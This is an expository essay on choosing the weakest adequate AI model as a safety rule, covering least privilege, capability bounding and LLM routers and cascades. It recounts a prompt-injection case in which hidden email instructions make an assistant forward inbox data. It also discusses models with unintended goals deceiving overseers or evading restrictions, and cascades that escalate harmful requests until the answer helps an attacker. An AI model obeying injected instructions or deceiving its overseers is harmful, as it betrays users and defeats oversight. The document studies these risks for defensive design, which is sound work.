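# Using the Least Capable Sufficient Model as a Safety Principle for AI Deployment

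## What the principle says and where it comes from

The principle of the least capable sufficient model is a proposed safety rule under which people who deploy AI systems assign each task to the weakest available model that can do it adequately. It borrows from the principle of least privilege in computer security. Engineers have long used that principle to give each part of a system only the permissions it needs. The newer rule limits a component's abilities rather than its permissions, on the reasoning that a less capable model has fewer ways to cause harm.

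### One task and its open choices

The rule applies, for example, to an assistant that summarizes incoming email, a case described in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, and the entry is part of its list of the ten main security risks for software built on large language models. In the example, the developer connects the assistant to a mailbox through a plug-in that can both read and send email, although summarizing requires only reading. An attacker emails the user a message with instructions buried in it, and the assistant follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material a model reads to make it act against its user or operator.

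OWASP calls the underlying fault excessive agency and offers three remedies. The developer can pick a plug-in that only reads mail, log in to the mail service with read-only permission, or make the user press "send" on every draft. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

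None of the three remedies restricts which model the developer uses. OWASP's advice on tools, permissions and approvals would be the same whether the developer gave mailbox access to the most capable model on the market or to a small one that does little besides summarize text.

### Stating the rule

For a task *t*, let *q(m, t)* be the quality of model *m*'s work, *s(t)* the standard that the work has to meet, and *c(m)* the model's capability. The rule is that the developer uses the model with the lowest *c(m)* among those with *q(m, t)* ≥ *s(t)*. This is the least capable sufficient model. "Strong" and "weak" here mean more and less capable relative to the other models a system can choose between.

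Both *s* and *c* are harder to determine than the formula suggests. Suppose an office assistant summarizes 1,000 emails a week and the developer wants 98% of the summaries to be accurate. A small model that gets 98.5% right passes, so the rule selects it over a large model that gets 99.8% right. The office then has 15 bad summaries a week instead of 2. That is acceptable if a bad summary means that someone has to open the original message, but unacceptable if it hides a court deadline. So the standard has to reflect the harm a mistake would cause, which an average score leaves out. The choice of test emails also matters, since a small model might handle ordinary mail as well as a large one and still do much worse on a hostile message. Nobody knows the quality of an answer before a model has produced it, so a working system has to predict quality in advance or check it afterwards.

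A different problem with capability is that models cannot be ranked in a single order. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, published in early 2025, Mateusz pointed out that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, did worse than the older GPT-4o on some language understanding tasks. o1 also answered PhD-level questions competently but could not play tic-tac-toe optimally. Developers have long since replaced those models, but whenever two models each outscore the other on some tasks, neither is simply "the weaker one".

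A developer can force models into a single order by using their average score across many tests, their price, or their number of parameters (adjustable values, a rough measure of size). For safety, it would make more sense to rank models by the abilities that could cause harm, such as breaking into computers, and ignore unrelated ones, such as writing poetry. That requires a separate measurement for each danger. Mateusz also points out that a model's abilities change with its surroundings. They expand when a developer adds software that lets the model use tools and work in steps, and they can shrink when someone monitors its reasoning. Strictly speaking, *c* should therefore describe the whole system.

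Capability minimization is the broader practice of limiting the capability of the model used for a task, as distinct from limiting what the model may access. Some authors use the term for limits on tools, which belong under least privilege.

### Least privilege: what a component may do

Least privilege dates from the era of shared mainframes. In 1974 the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer listed it among five design principles in an article on the security of Multics, an early system that many people used at once. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that Saltzer and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial a year later. The tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave eight principles, the sixth of which was that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

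Their main reason was that the principle limits the damage an accident or error can do to what the privileges of the program in which it happens allow. They added that fewer privileged programs means fewer unplanned interactions among them, and fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They gave the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example of the same principle.

An airline booking system they describe earlier in the tutorial shows what kind of limit this is. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for certain flights. The airline might withhold that power from reservation agents so that a police request for a passenger list goes to the right level of management. All reservation agents have the same authority, regardless of their intelligence.

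In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder is authorized to use some object. AI researchers use the same word for what a model has the skill to do. A security engineer who hears "minimize capabilities" may therefore think of revoking tickets, when the speaker means using a less able model.

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) draw the distinction formally in a decision-theoretic account of when a person should delegate a decision to an AI system. The person weighs how far the system's values diverge from their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and its "reach", meaning the acts available to it. Reach is roughly what least privilege controls. Accuracy is a component of ability, and a person delegating a decision would normally want more of it. This suggests that reducing ability can make a system worse at its task in a way that removing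 unneeded permissions does not. A mail summarizer works just as well without permission to send mail, but it may summarize worse if the developer swaps in a smaller model.

One reason to limit a component's ability as well as its permissions is that a capable component may find ways around those permissions. If permissions were enforced perfectly, there would be little reason to limit ability, because even a clever program could not read a file it had no access to. But Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles because no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and they reported that test attacks on many general-purpose systems had all succeeded. A component that can search for such flaws itself poses a different kind of risk from a payroll program. Mateusz makes this argument about AI directly, saying that restrictions developers add after training hold only if the model lacks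 the skill to get around them.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" says that its design principles "serve best as warnings" and are not absolute rules. A violation should prompt a careful review of the design, though the trouble may turn out to be unimportant.

### Bounding ability

Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, used different reasoning to argue for limits on ability. Arbital's *Minimality principle*, an undated entry in an online encyclopedia with a large section on alignment, concerns the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities or better. It assumes that a slightly more powerful system is slightly more dangerous, and concludes that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop later ones from destroying the world.

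The entry takes the unusual step of judging a plan's danger by how dangerous the required machine thinking is, so the least dangerous plan may not be the one with the fewest risky-looking physical actions. The same restraint applies inside the system. If searching for strategies across every possible domain is a hazardous kind of thought, then most operations should search within one domain. Wider searches should be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit each one and check its results. The entry also calls this approach the "Principle of Least Everything". The entry contains no advice on choosing between two existing models, and its premise is an assumption about very powerful systems that may not carry over to an email assistant. It contributes the idea that designers can limit a system's thinking as well as its actions.

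Mateusz's proposal, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, is closer to engineering. It describes a "Bounded AI", which can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under constraints in that domain. Mateusz pictures a space with one dimension for each capability. A system past one threshold in that space can deliver most of the benefits people hope for from very advanced AI, and a system past a second, higher threshold makes a catastrophe possible. Systems in the "Goldilocks Zone" between the two thresholds are strong in some capabilities and weak in others.

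One of the post's examples is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It needs to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it should not be good at persuading people or know enough computer engineering to copy itself out of the lab. Mateusz cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as evidence that such systems can be valuable, since it could remove some bottlenecks in biological research and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

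The proposal is weakest where useful and harmful skills are the same. For a software-writing agent, Mateusz lists programming as a required ability and deliberately planting vulnerabilities as a forbidden one, but it is hard to see how a model could have the first without the second. The post calls such domains "high-risk" and concedes that they are common. It also leaves open whether the Goldilocks Zone exists. Bounded AI further requires adjusting many abilities separately, but a developer choosing among general-purpose models can adjust only overall capability, because smaller models in a family tend to be weaker at nearly everything.

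The fullest statement of the principle as a design rule is in the Delegation Risk Framework, a website on how to divide work among AI components that may not be trustworthy. Its page *The Family of "Least X" Principles* uses least privilege as the model for limits on memory, autonomy, computation, knowledge of the wider system and more. Under "least intelligence", each component gets the "minimum cognitive capability needed for its task". The site's *5-Minute Introduction* puts this more bluntly as "Dumbest implementation that works".

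Under a companion principle, "least generality", designers start with the least general option and move to the next more general one only when the current one cannot do the job.

| Rung | Implementation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed rules | Reject any input that contains the database command "DROP TABLE" |
| 2 | Deterministic algorithms | A parser that follows a formal grammar |
| 3 | Narrow models trained for one job | A model that only summarizes biology papers |
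| 4 | General models under constraints | GPT-4 with extensive prompts and tests |
| 5 | General models | GPT-4 or Claude without those constraints |
| 6 | Reinforcement-learning agents and self-modifying systems | An agent that changes its strategy in response to feedback |

The framework's standard example is a checker for SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and in an SQL injection attack someone types database commands into, say, a login form, and a poorly written program runs them. The framework rules out training a system through trial and error to spot the problem, as well as asking a general model "is this secure?" A language model with a detailed prompt and a large test suite of known vulnerabilities is acceptable. Ordinary code that parses the SQL and matches patterns is better, and a parser with mathematically proved security properties is best.

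This example is favorable to the principle because the least general tool is also the most reliable one for the job, so the designer gives up nothing by choosing it. The framework's counterexample is generating scientific hypotheses, where a general model is the right choice because rules would only list known patterns. The model cannot act, and other components evaluate its output, so a failure produces only bad ideas. Summarizing email falls between these two cases, because no set of rules can specify a good summary, but a narrow model on the third rung might well be enough.

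The argument for the ladder has two parts. First, testers can try most of the situations a narrow system will meet, which is impossible for a general one. Second, a general model can reason about subjects such as testing and deception, unlike a model that only knows how to summarize papers. The first part is stronger because it does not depend on any theory of what goals models might have.

The ladder, however, conflates several properties. AlphaFold is narrow but extremely able, while a small chatbot is general but not very able. The large and small versions of the same chatbot are on the same rung, so a company choosing between them can apply least intelligence but not least generality. The top two rungs also largely overlap, because developers now train most general models partly by reinforcement learning.

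The Delegation Risk Framework's *Concrete Example* applies the principles to an imaginary assistant for research on protein folding. Ordinary code searches for papers, and a small model of seven billion parameters, trained only for this purpose, summarizes them. A leading model proposes hypotheses, a role that gives it little power. The component that sets the overall research strategy, where a scheming model could do the most damage, uses an old model at the level of GPT-3.5, with fixed rules filtering its output. The stated reason is that a less capable model is less risky in a strategic role. The example does not address whether GPT-3.5 would choose sensible research strategies, which is the important question for a rule that requires the model to be sufficient for its task.

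According to the Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site*, Ozzie Gooen wrote the framework with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude, producing roughly 100,000 words in a few days. Gooen calls it exploratory writing and warns that some details may be inaccurate, that the numbers are illustrative and that nobody has tested the recommendations in production. Gooen worked on forecasting at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and announced in June 2026 that the institute was moving into maintenance mode. The site is undated, but it must be from after late 2023, because it cites Redwood Research's work on AI control, which first appeared then. The framework is useful as a clear statement of an idea, but it contains no evidence that the idea works.

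### Four ways a deployment can do harm

Whether a weaker model is safer depends on what might go wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts the routes to harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from the interplay of many people, organizations and AI systems, so the choice of model for a single request hardly affects them. The paper has no separate category for manipulation by an outsider, but the email example shows that one is needed, because the user there is innocent and the model has no aim of its own. A choice of model can therefore be judged against four kinds of harm: a user misuses the model, the model pursues something unintended, an outsider manipulates it, or it makes a mistake.

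Using a weaker model should reduce the risk of misuse, because someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a network gets less help from a model that knows less and reasons less well. The benefit is largest for dual-use requests, which can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, because flatly refusing them would also turn away the many people who ask for good reasons. The weaker model offers this protection only if it falls below the level at which its help makes a difference and refuses harmful requests about as readily as the stronger model. With poor safety training, a weaker model could give more help with harmful requests than the stronger one would.

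Using a weaker model should also reduce the risk from unintended goals, because deceiving an overseer, finding a hole in the restrictions and keeping a false story consistent all take planning. The Delegation Risk Framework relies on this reasoning when it recommends tight limits on computation for high-risk components. A weak model with a bad goal is also easier to catch.

Using a stronger model has two opposing effects on the risk of outside manipulation. A stronger model may be better at recognizing that a sentence inside an email is not an instruction from its user, but once fooled, it will also carry out the attacker's instructions more competently. Even a small model can carry out the email attack, which only requires searching an inbox and forwarding a message. The missing "send" function is what prevents the theft, so least privilege provides most of the protection against this harm,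 and the choice of model may provide none.

A weaker model tends to make more honest mistakes. OWASP lists a "poorly-performing model" among the common triggers of damaging actions, next to prompt injection. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rates severe harm from mistakes as much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because no adversary is involved and ordinary engineering practices such as testing greatly reduce the risk. But in routine work such as summarizing office email, less severe mistakes are likely to be the harm that people actually encounter.

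The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Formalization* defines the risk of delegating a task as the sum, over every possible harm, of its probability times the damage it would do. It distinguishes between accident risk, which comes from errors, and defection risk, which comes from a component pursuing its own goal. Replacing a strong model with a weak one should lower the defection terms and raise the accident terms, so the total risk may rise or fall. The case for the principle is therefore strongest where a task is easy enough that both models rarely make mistakes, or where the possible misuse is so grave that reducing it justifies extra mistakes. It is weak for difficult, high-stakes work with trustworthy users, such as checking a drug dose.

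### Systems that choose a model

Several kinds of software already make this choice automatically. A router chooses a model for each request before any model answers it. A cascade tries a weak model first and passes the request to a stronger one if the answer looks inadequate. Developers built both mainly to save money.

A fallback hands a request from a strong model to a weaker one when a safety check flags it. The check is usually a safety classifier, a small model that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. Flagging a harmless request is a false positive. Fallbacks only partly fit the principle, because the danger of the topic triggers the switch and the weaker model may not be sufficient for what the user asked.

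Misrouting means sending a request to the wrong model. Downward misrouting sends it to a model too weak for the task, which leads to more honest mistakes. Upward misrouting sends it to a stronger model than the task needs, which wastes money and, if the principle is sound, adds risk without benefit. Researchers compare a router with two baselines. The first is the oracle, a hypothetical router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly and so gets the best result possible from those models. The second is the best single model, which is the one in the pool with the highest average score, used for every request. A router that scores below the best single model gives worse answers overall, so only lower cost or lower risk could justify using it.

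## FrugalGPT and RouteLLM: how cascades and routers cut costs

Software that chooses a model for each request was first built to cut costs. In March 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, cost 150 times as much per input token (the short chunk of text by which providers bill) as the small open model GPT-J. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gives the example of a small business whose 15,000 customers send it 360,000 support questions a month. Answering them all with GPT-4 would have cost about $21,000 a month.

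Three Stanford researchers proposed a cascade in FrugalGPT. A year later, a group based mainly at UC Berkeley published RouteLLM, a router. The models and prices in both papers are long out of date, but new work on model choice still starts from these two designs.

### How a FrugalGPT cascade works

A FrugalGPT cascade has an ordered list of models, a scorer that judges each answer, a threshold for every model except the last, and a budget. Chen and colleagues built one for HEADLINES, a set of 10,000 financial news headlines. The task is to label each headline "up", "down", "neutral" or "none" according to what it implies about the price of gold. For each headline, the cascade works as follows:

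1. GPT-J suggests a label. The scorer reads the headline and the label and produces a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.96, the cascade returns the label and stops.
2. Otherwise J1-Large, a somewhat bigger model from the company AI21, suggests a label. The cascade returns it if the score is above 0.37.
3. Otherwise GPT-4 suggests a label, and the cascade returns it whatever it is.

The scorer is a version of DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any of the models whose answers it scores. Chen and colleagues trained it on headlines with known labels to predict whether a given answer is correct.

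The user sets only the budget, an average cost per request. An optimizer then chooses a list of three models from the twelve, along with the thresholds, to get the most correct answers on the training examples within that budget. To keep the search manageable, it skips lists whose models nearly always agree, since trying another model adds little if it gives the same answer.

The HEADLINES cascade had a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, and it was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 alone. It could outperform GPT-4 because the models made different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a given cheaper model was right. For example, GPT-4 mislabeled "Gold off the lows after dismal U.S. GDP data", and the cascade labeled it correctly.

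Chen and colleagues also measured how much a cascade could cut costs while matching the best single model. It saved 98.3% on HEADLINES, 73.3% on a legal task (deciding whether a sentence overrules an earlier case) and 59.2% on a reading comprehension task. The 98% figure became the paper's main claim. The journal version, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), covers newer models such as Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5.

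These conditions were favorable because each test set asks the same kind of question thousands of times, every question has a known answer, and the scorer trained on examples from the same set. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a cascade needs labeled examples that resemble the requests it will receive. The operator of a general assistant, whose users ask for anything from recipes to legal advice, would struggle to collect them.

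At the second threshold, 0.37, the cascade accepts answers from J1-Large that the scorer rates as fairly doubtful, presumably because another call would use up budget and GPT-4 might be wrong too. The thresholds in a FrugalGPT cascade therefore reflect what the budget can buy rather than what counts as an adequate answer, which the principle of the least capable sufficient model would require them to define.

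Later work suggests that a cascade usually doesn't need a third model. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) compared two-model cascades with longer ones and found that the extra models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons. The largest gain was 0.43 percentage points.

### What a cascade costs

For a cascade of two models, let *w* be the cost of a call to the weak model, *j* the cost of judging its answer, *s* the cost of a call to the strong model, and *e* the escalation rate, meaning the share of requests that go on to the strong model. The expected cost per request is

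*w* + *j* + *e* × *s*

Every request incurs *w* and *j*, and the fraction *e* that is escalated also incurs *s*. Always using the strong model costs *s* per request, so the cascade costs more than that once *e* rises above 1 − (*w* + *j*)/*s*.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses hypothetical prices typical of September 2026. For 1,000 requests of ordinary length, the weak model costs $0.60, the strong model costs $15, and a simple automatic check of the weak model's answers costs $0.03. If the cascade escalates 10% of requests to the strong model, the total is $0.60 + $0.03 + $1.50 = $2.13, about a seventh of the cost of sending every request to the strong model. The cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 95.8% of requests (1 − 0.63/15), so it can do so even if the weak model fails most of the time.

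The costs change if another language model has to judge the answers. The table is based on the assumption that having this model judge an answer costs as much as having it write one.

| Judge | Judging cost per 1,000 requests | Total cost at 10% escalation | Break-even escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | $0.03 | $2.13 | 95.8% |
| Mid-priced model | $6.00 | $8.10 | 56% |
| The strong model itself | $15.00 | $17.10 | None; it always costs more |

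This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a cascade for safety. Cheap automatic checks can confirm that an output is a date or that a program passes its tests. Deciding whether medical advice is sound takes judgment, and a judge good enough to do it may cost about as much as having the strong model answer.

Elbakoury and colleagues also ran a real cascade on 1,319 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K test, using two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. A separate call to Luna rated each of Luna's answers from 0 to 100. The cascade got 97.95% of the problems right and Sol alone got 97.88%, a difference of about one problem. Sol alone cost 2.19 times as much as the cascade, or 2.70 times as much if the cost of the rating calls is left out.

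The formula covers only money. A judge that accepts nearly everything keeps *e* low and the bill small while letting wrong answers through. Elbakoury and colleagues report a further test with small Qwen models. One checker accepted any answer it rated 90 or higher, and about four in five of the answers it accepted were wrong. A plain program that compared answers with the source text accepted only 27% of the first answers, but none of those were wrong.

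Escalation can also make an answer worse. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) points out that a cascade gains accuracy only when the weak model is wrong and the strong one is right. If both are right or both are wrong, the second call doesn't improve accuracy, and if only the weak model is right, the cascade replaces a good answer with a bad one. If a judge escalates whatever the weak model is likely to get wrong, most of the money spent on escalation may therefore go to requests that both models get wrong. The GSM8K experiment showed a mild form of this, since Sol solved 94.12% of the problems that reached it after a rejection, compared with 97.88% of all problems.

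### How RouteLLM predicts which model will win

Cascades sometimes waste money on answers they discard. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by choosing a model before any has answered. It trains a small program, the router, to read a request and estimate the probability that people would prefer the strong model's answer to the weak model's. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the router uses the strong model, and otherwise it uses the weak one. With the threshold at 0.7, for example, a request with an estimate of 0.6 goes to the weak model. Raising the threshold saves money but usually lowers quality.

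The training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 votes, but these covered 64 models, and each pair accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes on average. They therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by their Arena ratings, and counted the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. This let them use votes between any strong model and any weak one as evidence of which prompts need a strong model. They trained the router on the prompts and the winners, without the answers.

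There were too few votes, so Ong and colleagues added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700. For one benchmark, they instead added about 1,500 exam questions with known answers.

RouteLLM tested four kinds of router. One gives more weight to votes on prompts that resemble the new request. Another uses matrix factorization, a technique from recommendation systems, to score how well each model suits a prompt. The other two are language models adapted for routing: BERT, which is small, and the much larger Llama 3 8B. Running even the most expensive of the four added no more than 0.4% to the cost of a GPT-4 answer.

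### CPT(50%) and the size of the savings

Ong and colleagues compare routers by their call-performance threshold (CPT), the smallest share of requests a router must send to the strong model to close a given fraction of the gap in average score between the weak and strong models. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 86 and the weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored roughly 64, so a router that scores 75 has closed half the gap. The share of requests needed to reach that score is called CPT(50%). A router that chose at random would need to send about half of the requests to GPT-4, while the best router on GSM8K needed to send 33.6%.

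| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Score with half the gap recovered | CPT(50%), random router | CPT(50%), best router | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (160 open-ended questions) | 9.3 | 8.8 | 49.0% | 13.4% | 3.66 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 86 | 75 | 50.0% | 33.6% | 1.49 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 81 | 75 | 50.1% | 35.4% | 1.41 |

The three ratios that Elbakoury and colleagues report as RouteLLM's cost savings match the original paper, but they are easy to misread. Ong and colleagues caption them as savings "over GPT-4", although they calculated each ratio by dividing the random router's share of GPT-4 calls by the best router's. The 3.66 therefore means that random routing would need 3.66 times as many GPT-4 calls as the best router to reach the same score.

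The savings are larger when compared with always using GPT-4. Ong and colleagues put GPT-4 at $24.70 per million tokens and Mixtral at $0.24. At those prices, and assuming requests of equal length, sending 13.4% of requests to GPT-4 and the rest to Mixtral costs about a seventh as much as sending them all to GPT-4. On the other two benchmarks, the cost falls to a little over a third. But the cheaper service also performs worse than GPT-4, because the router recovers only half the performance gap between the two models.

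Giving up half the performance gap between the weak and strong models can mean many more errors. Ong and colleagues describe a score of 75 on GSM8K as 87% of GPT-4's quality, but that score means 25 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 14. Elbakoury and colleagues warn about targets of this kind because, if a strong model is right 99% of the time, keeping 95% of its score allows nearly six times as many errors.

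The savings shrink as the required quality rises. When the router must recover 80% of the gap, the ratios fall to 2.49 on MT Bench, 1.27 on GSM8K and 1.14 on MMLU. On MMLU, even the best router then sends 70% of the questions to GPT-4.

The best router also differed by benchmark, and Ong and colleagues could not explain why. When trained only on the Arena votes, none of the four routers did much better than chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and BERT did considerably worse than chance on MT Bench. Adding training data that resembled the test improved performance. The same routers worked about as well on MT Bench when Ong and colleagues swapped in Claude 3 or Llama 3.1 models without retraining the routers. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, suspected that routers rely more on the type of request than on its difficulty, because the routers sent even very simple arithmetic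 and coding problems to the strong model.

### What these systems optimize

FrugalGPT maximizes average quality within a budget, and RouteLLM minimizes cost at a given average quality. Many later routers combine the two. The routers in *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, maximize quality minus a weighted cost. None of these objectives includes the danger of using a capable model.

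They differ from the principle of the least capable sufficient model in two other ways. First, they work with averages, whereas the principle sets a standard for each task. Elbakoury and colleagues illustrate the difference with two equally common kinds of request. On the first, the weak model's quality is 0.79 and the strong model's is 0.80. On the second, the figures are 0.81 and 1.00. If the standard is 0.80, the principle calls for the strong model on the first kind and the weak one on the second. A cost-minimizing router with the budget to use the strong model on only one kind does the opposite, since the strong model adds 0.19 on the second kind and only 0.01 on the first. For most purposes the router's choice is better, averaging 0.895 instead of 0.805. But it leaves the first kind below the standard, which would matter if 0.80 were a safety requirement.

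A high average can also hide serious failures. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a weak model answers 99% of requests correctly, and the other 1% are all one type of question about how medicines interact. Sending everything to the weak model meets a 99% target but gets every one of those questions wrong. They suggest setting a separate minimum for each group of requests, which means someone has to decide in advance which groups need protecting. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that a router should weigh both the likelihood of an error and the damage it would do.

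The other difference is that these systems minimize price, which is only a proxy for capability. Chen and colleagues found that AI21's J1 cost more than GPT-3 on HEADLINES and did worse. On their reading comprehension task, GPT-3 was the best single model, ahead of GPT-4. Feng and colleagues found that always using the largest of 18 models cost the most and gave only mediocre results, because smaller models correctly answered many of the questions the largest got wrong. Prices also change for commercial reasons. If a provider halves the price of a strong model, a cost-minimizing router will use it more, even though its capability hasn't changed.

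Still, price and capability are related closely enough that these systems suggest how much work weak models could do. In *LLMRank*, Agrawal and Gupta (2025) looked at about 34,600 prompts answered by 11 older models, leaving out those that no model solved. For 52.8% of them, the cheapest model to give the best answer had fewer than 20 billion parameters. GPT-4 was that model for only 2%.

Part of the oracle's result is luck. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, scored 26.6% on the test prompts from MMLU, where each question has four options and guessing would get 25%. The oracle counts a weak model's lucky guesses as successes, but a real router cannot predict which guesses will be lucky. A small model must therefore have been reliably sufficient for less than 52.8% of the prompts.

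### Harmful and high-stakes requests

A cascade uses the weak model's answer to determine whether to escalate a request, so every request goes to the weak model first, including the ones an operator would least like it to handle.

Suppose a user asks for help writing malware. FrugalGPT's scorer estimates only whether an answer is correct, so if the weak model complies competently, the cascade returns its answer, and the strong model, which might have refused, never receives the request. If the weak model complies badly, its answer scores low and the cascade tries a stronger model. A refusal might also score low, since it does not answer the question, and so trigger the same escalation. FrugalGPT did not test harmful requests, so how often this would happen is unknown. But the design works against the main safety benefit of a weak model, which is that it gives a malicious user less help, because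 the cascade keeps adding capability until the answer is useful to the attacker. Preventing this takes a separate check for harm, before the first model answers or before the cascade escalates.

For an honest but high-stakes request, such as a question about a drug dose, the user's protection depends on the judge. If the weak model gives a fluent wrong answer and the judge accepts it, the request never reaches the strong model, which might have corrected it. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cascade that could still return an answer the judge had rejected if the last model failed under heavy load.

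Cascades are also better suited to text than to actions. An operator can discard a bad answer before the user sees it, but if the weak model is running an email account, it may have sent a bad message before the judge checks it. The operator could hold back every action until the judge approves it, but that is an application of least privilege because it restricts the model's permissions.

A router can send a risky request straight to the strong model. RouteLLM was not built to do this, because its training data records which answers people preferred and contains nothing about which requests are dangerous. When Kassem and colleagues tested its routers on a set of harmful prompts, most went to the weak model, which was much easier to jailbreak than the strong one.

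Operators can override a router with fixed rules. Elbakoury and colleagues write that most production systems send certain kinds of request, such as medical, legal, financial and security questions, to the strongest model regardless of how easy they look. They add that these rules should rely on information the operator controls, because a user can write "classify this as easy" in the message. Such a rule makes sense for a question about a drug dose, where the main danger is a mistake. It is less clear that it makes sense for a security question, because if the person asking is an attacker, their request goes to the most capable model available.

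## LLMRouterBench and the routing plateau: how often routers pick the wrong model

A system can give each task to the weakest sufficient model only if it can identify which models are sufficient. Two large studies from 2026 tested how well routers do this. In both, the best routers did somewhat better than a single well-chosen model used for everything, and much worse than the oracle, which selects models using advance information about which ones will answer correctly.

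### LLMRouterBench

In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 33 models answered questions from 21 datasets covering mathematics, programming, logic, factual knowledge, emotion recognition, instruction following and tool use. They then compared ten routing methods. Earlier papers had mostly used their own models and questions, so nobody could compare their results directly.

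The models form two pools. One has 20 small open models with seven to nine billion parameters each, tested on 15 datasets. The other has 13 flagship models of 2025, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, tested on ten mostly harder datasets. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers in each pool.

| Method of choosing | 20 small models | 13 flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 | 53.5 |
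| Best single model | 68.0 (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0 (GPT-5) |
| Best router | 71.9 (Avengers) | 68.6 (Avengers-Pro) |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Oracle | 91.6 | 85.7 |

With the small models, the best router beat the best single model by about four points and fell about 20 points short of the oracle. But these models are all roughly the same size, so the router was choosing between specialists, such as one model that is good at code and another that is good at math. The flagship pool is closer to the choice the principle requires because its models differ widely in ability and price. In that pool, the best router beat GPT-5 by less than three points.

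In both pools, choosing the model that was best on each question's dataset would have done slightly better than any router. Li and colleagues infer that routers get much of their gain from recognizing a question's broad subject. Avengers works in roughly this way, sorting past questions into 64 clusters by similarity and relying on the models that did best in the cluster nearest to the new question.

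Several methods did worse than the best single model. RouterDC scored 61.3 with the small models, almost seven points below Qwen3-8B. In the flagship tests, HybridLLM and a version of FrugalGPT's cascade chose between GPT-5 and the cheaper Qwen3-235B. HybridLLM scored 57.6 and the cascade scored 59.7. The router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models, scored 49.7 on the nine datasets it could attempt. GPT-5, one of the models the router could have chosen, averaged 65.6 on those nine.

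Routers also saved less money than they could have. The cheapest router setting that matched GPT-5's accuracy cost 31.7% less than GPT-5. The oracle, which picks the cheapest model that answers correctly, scored almost 20 points higher than GPT-5 and cost less than a fifth as much. In theory, weaker models could have handled far more of the queries.

Li and colleagues trace much of the shortfall to questions that few models can answer. For 11.9% of the questions in the small-model test, at most three of the 20 models were right, and Avengers chose a correct model for only 24.6% of those questions.

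### The routing plateau

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods, running 21 on five benchmarks. The gap between the best and fifth-best methods averaged only 0.22 percentage points, and none of the testable differences among the top five was statistically significant.

One of the leading routers used a very simple rule called k-nearest neighbours (kNN). A small language model called an encoder turns each request into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar numbers. For a new request, kNN finds the most similar past requests, looks up which models answered them correctly, and picks the model with the best record.

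| Benchmark | kNN's accuracy | Best method's accuracy | Spread of top five (points) | Hard questions' share of the gap to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 | 64.1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 68.36% | 68.38% | 0.07 | 64.8% |
| EmbedLLM | 67.16% | 67.51% | 0.52 | 80.7% |
| R2-Bench | 82.08% | 82.12% | 0.23 | 68.0% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 86.78% | 86.85% | 0.21 | 53.3% |

Even the best combination of method and encoder fell between 10.6 and 29.4 points short of the oracle, depending on the benchmark. More than half of the gap came from questions that only a few of the available models answered correctly.

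Routers did poorly on the questions in Nine-by-30k that few models answered correctly. Lu and colleagues built Nine-by-30k with nine models, and only one to three of them were right on 14% of its questions. The oracle always picks a correct model for these questions, but the routers did so only about a third of the time. Choosing at random would succeed between 11% and 33% of the time, depending on how many models were right. On easier questions, the routers were only about seven points behind the oracle.

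### Why routers stop at the same level

Lu and colleagues propose that routers learn which models are good on average but not which will answer a particular question correctly. Their main evidence is that routers chose much the same models for hard questions as for all questions. The routers strongly favored the model with the best overall record, although correct answers to hard questions were spread more evenly across the models.

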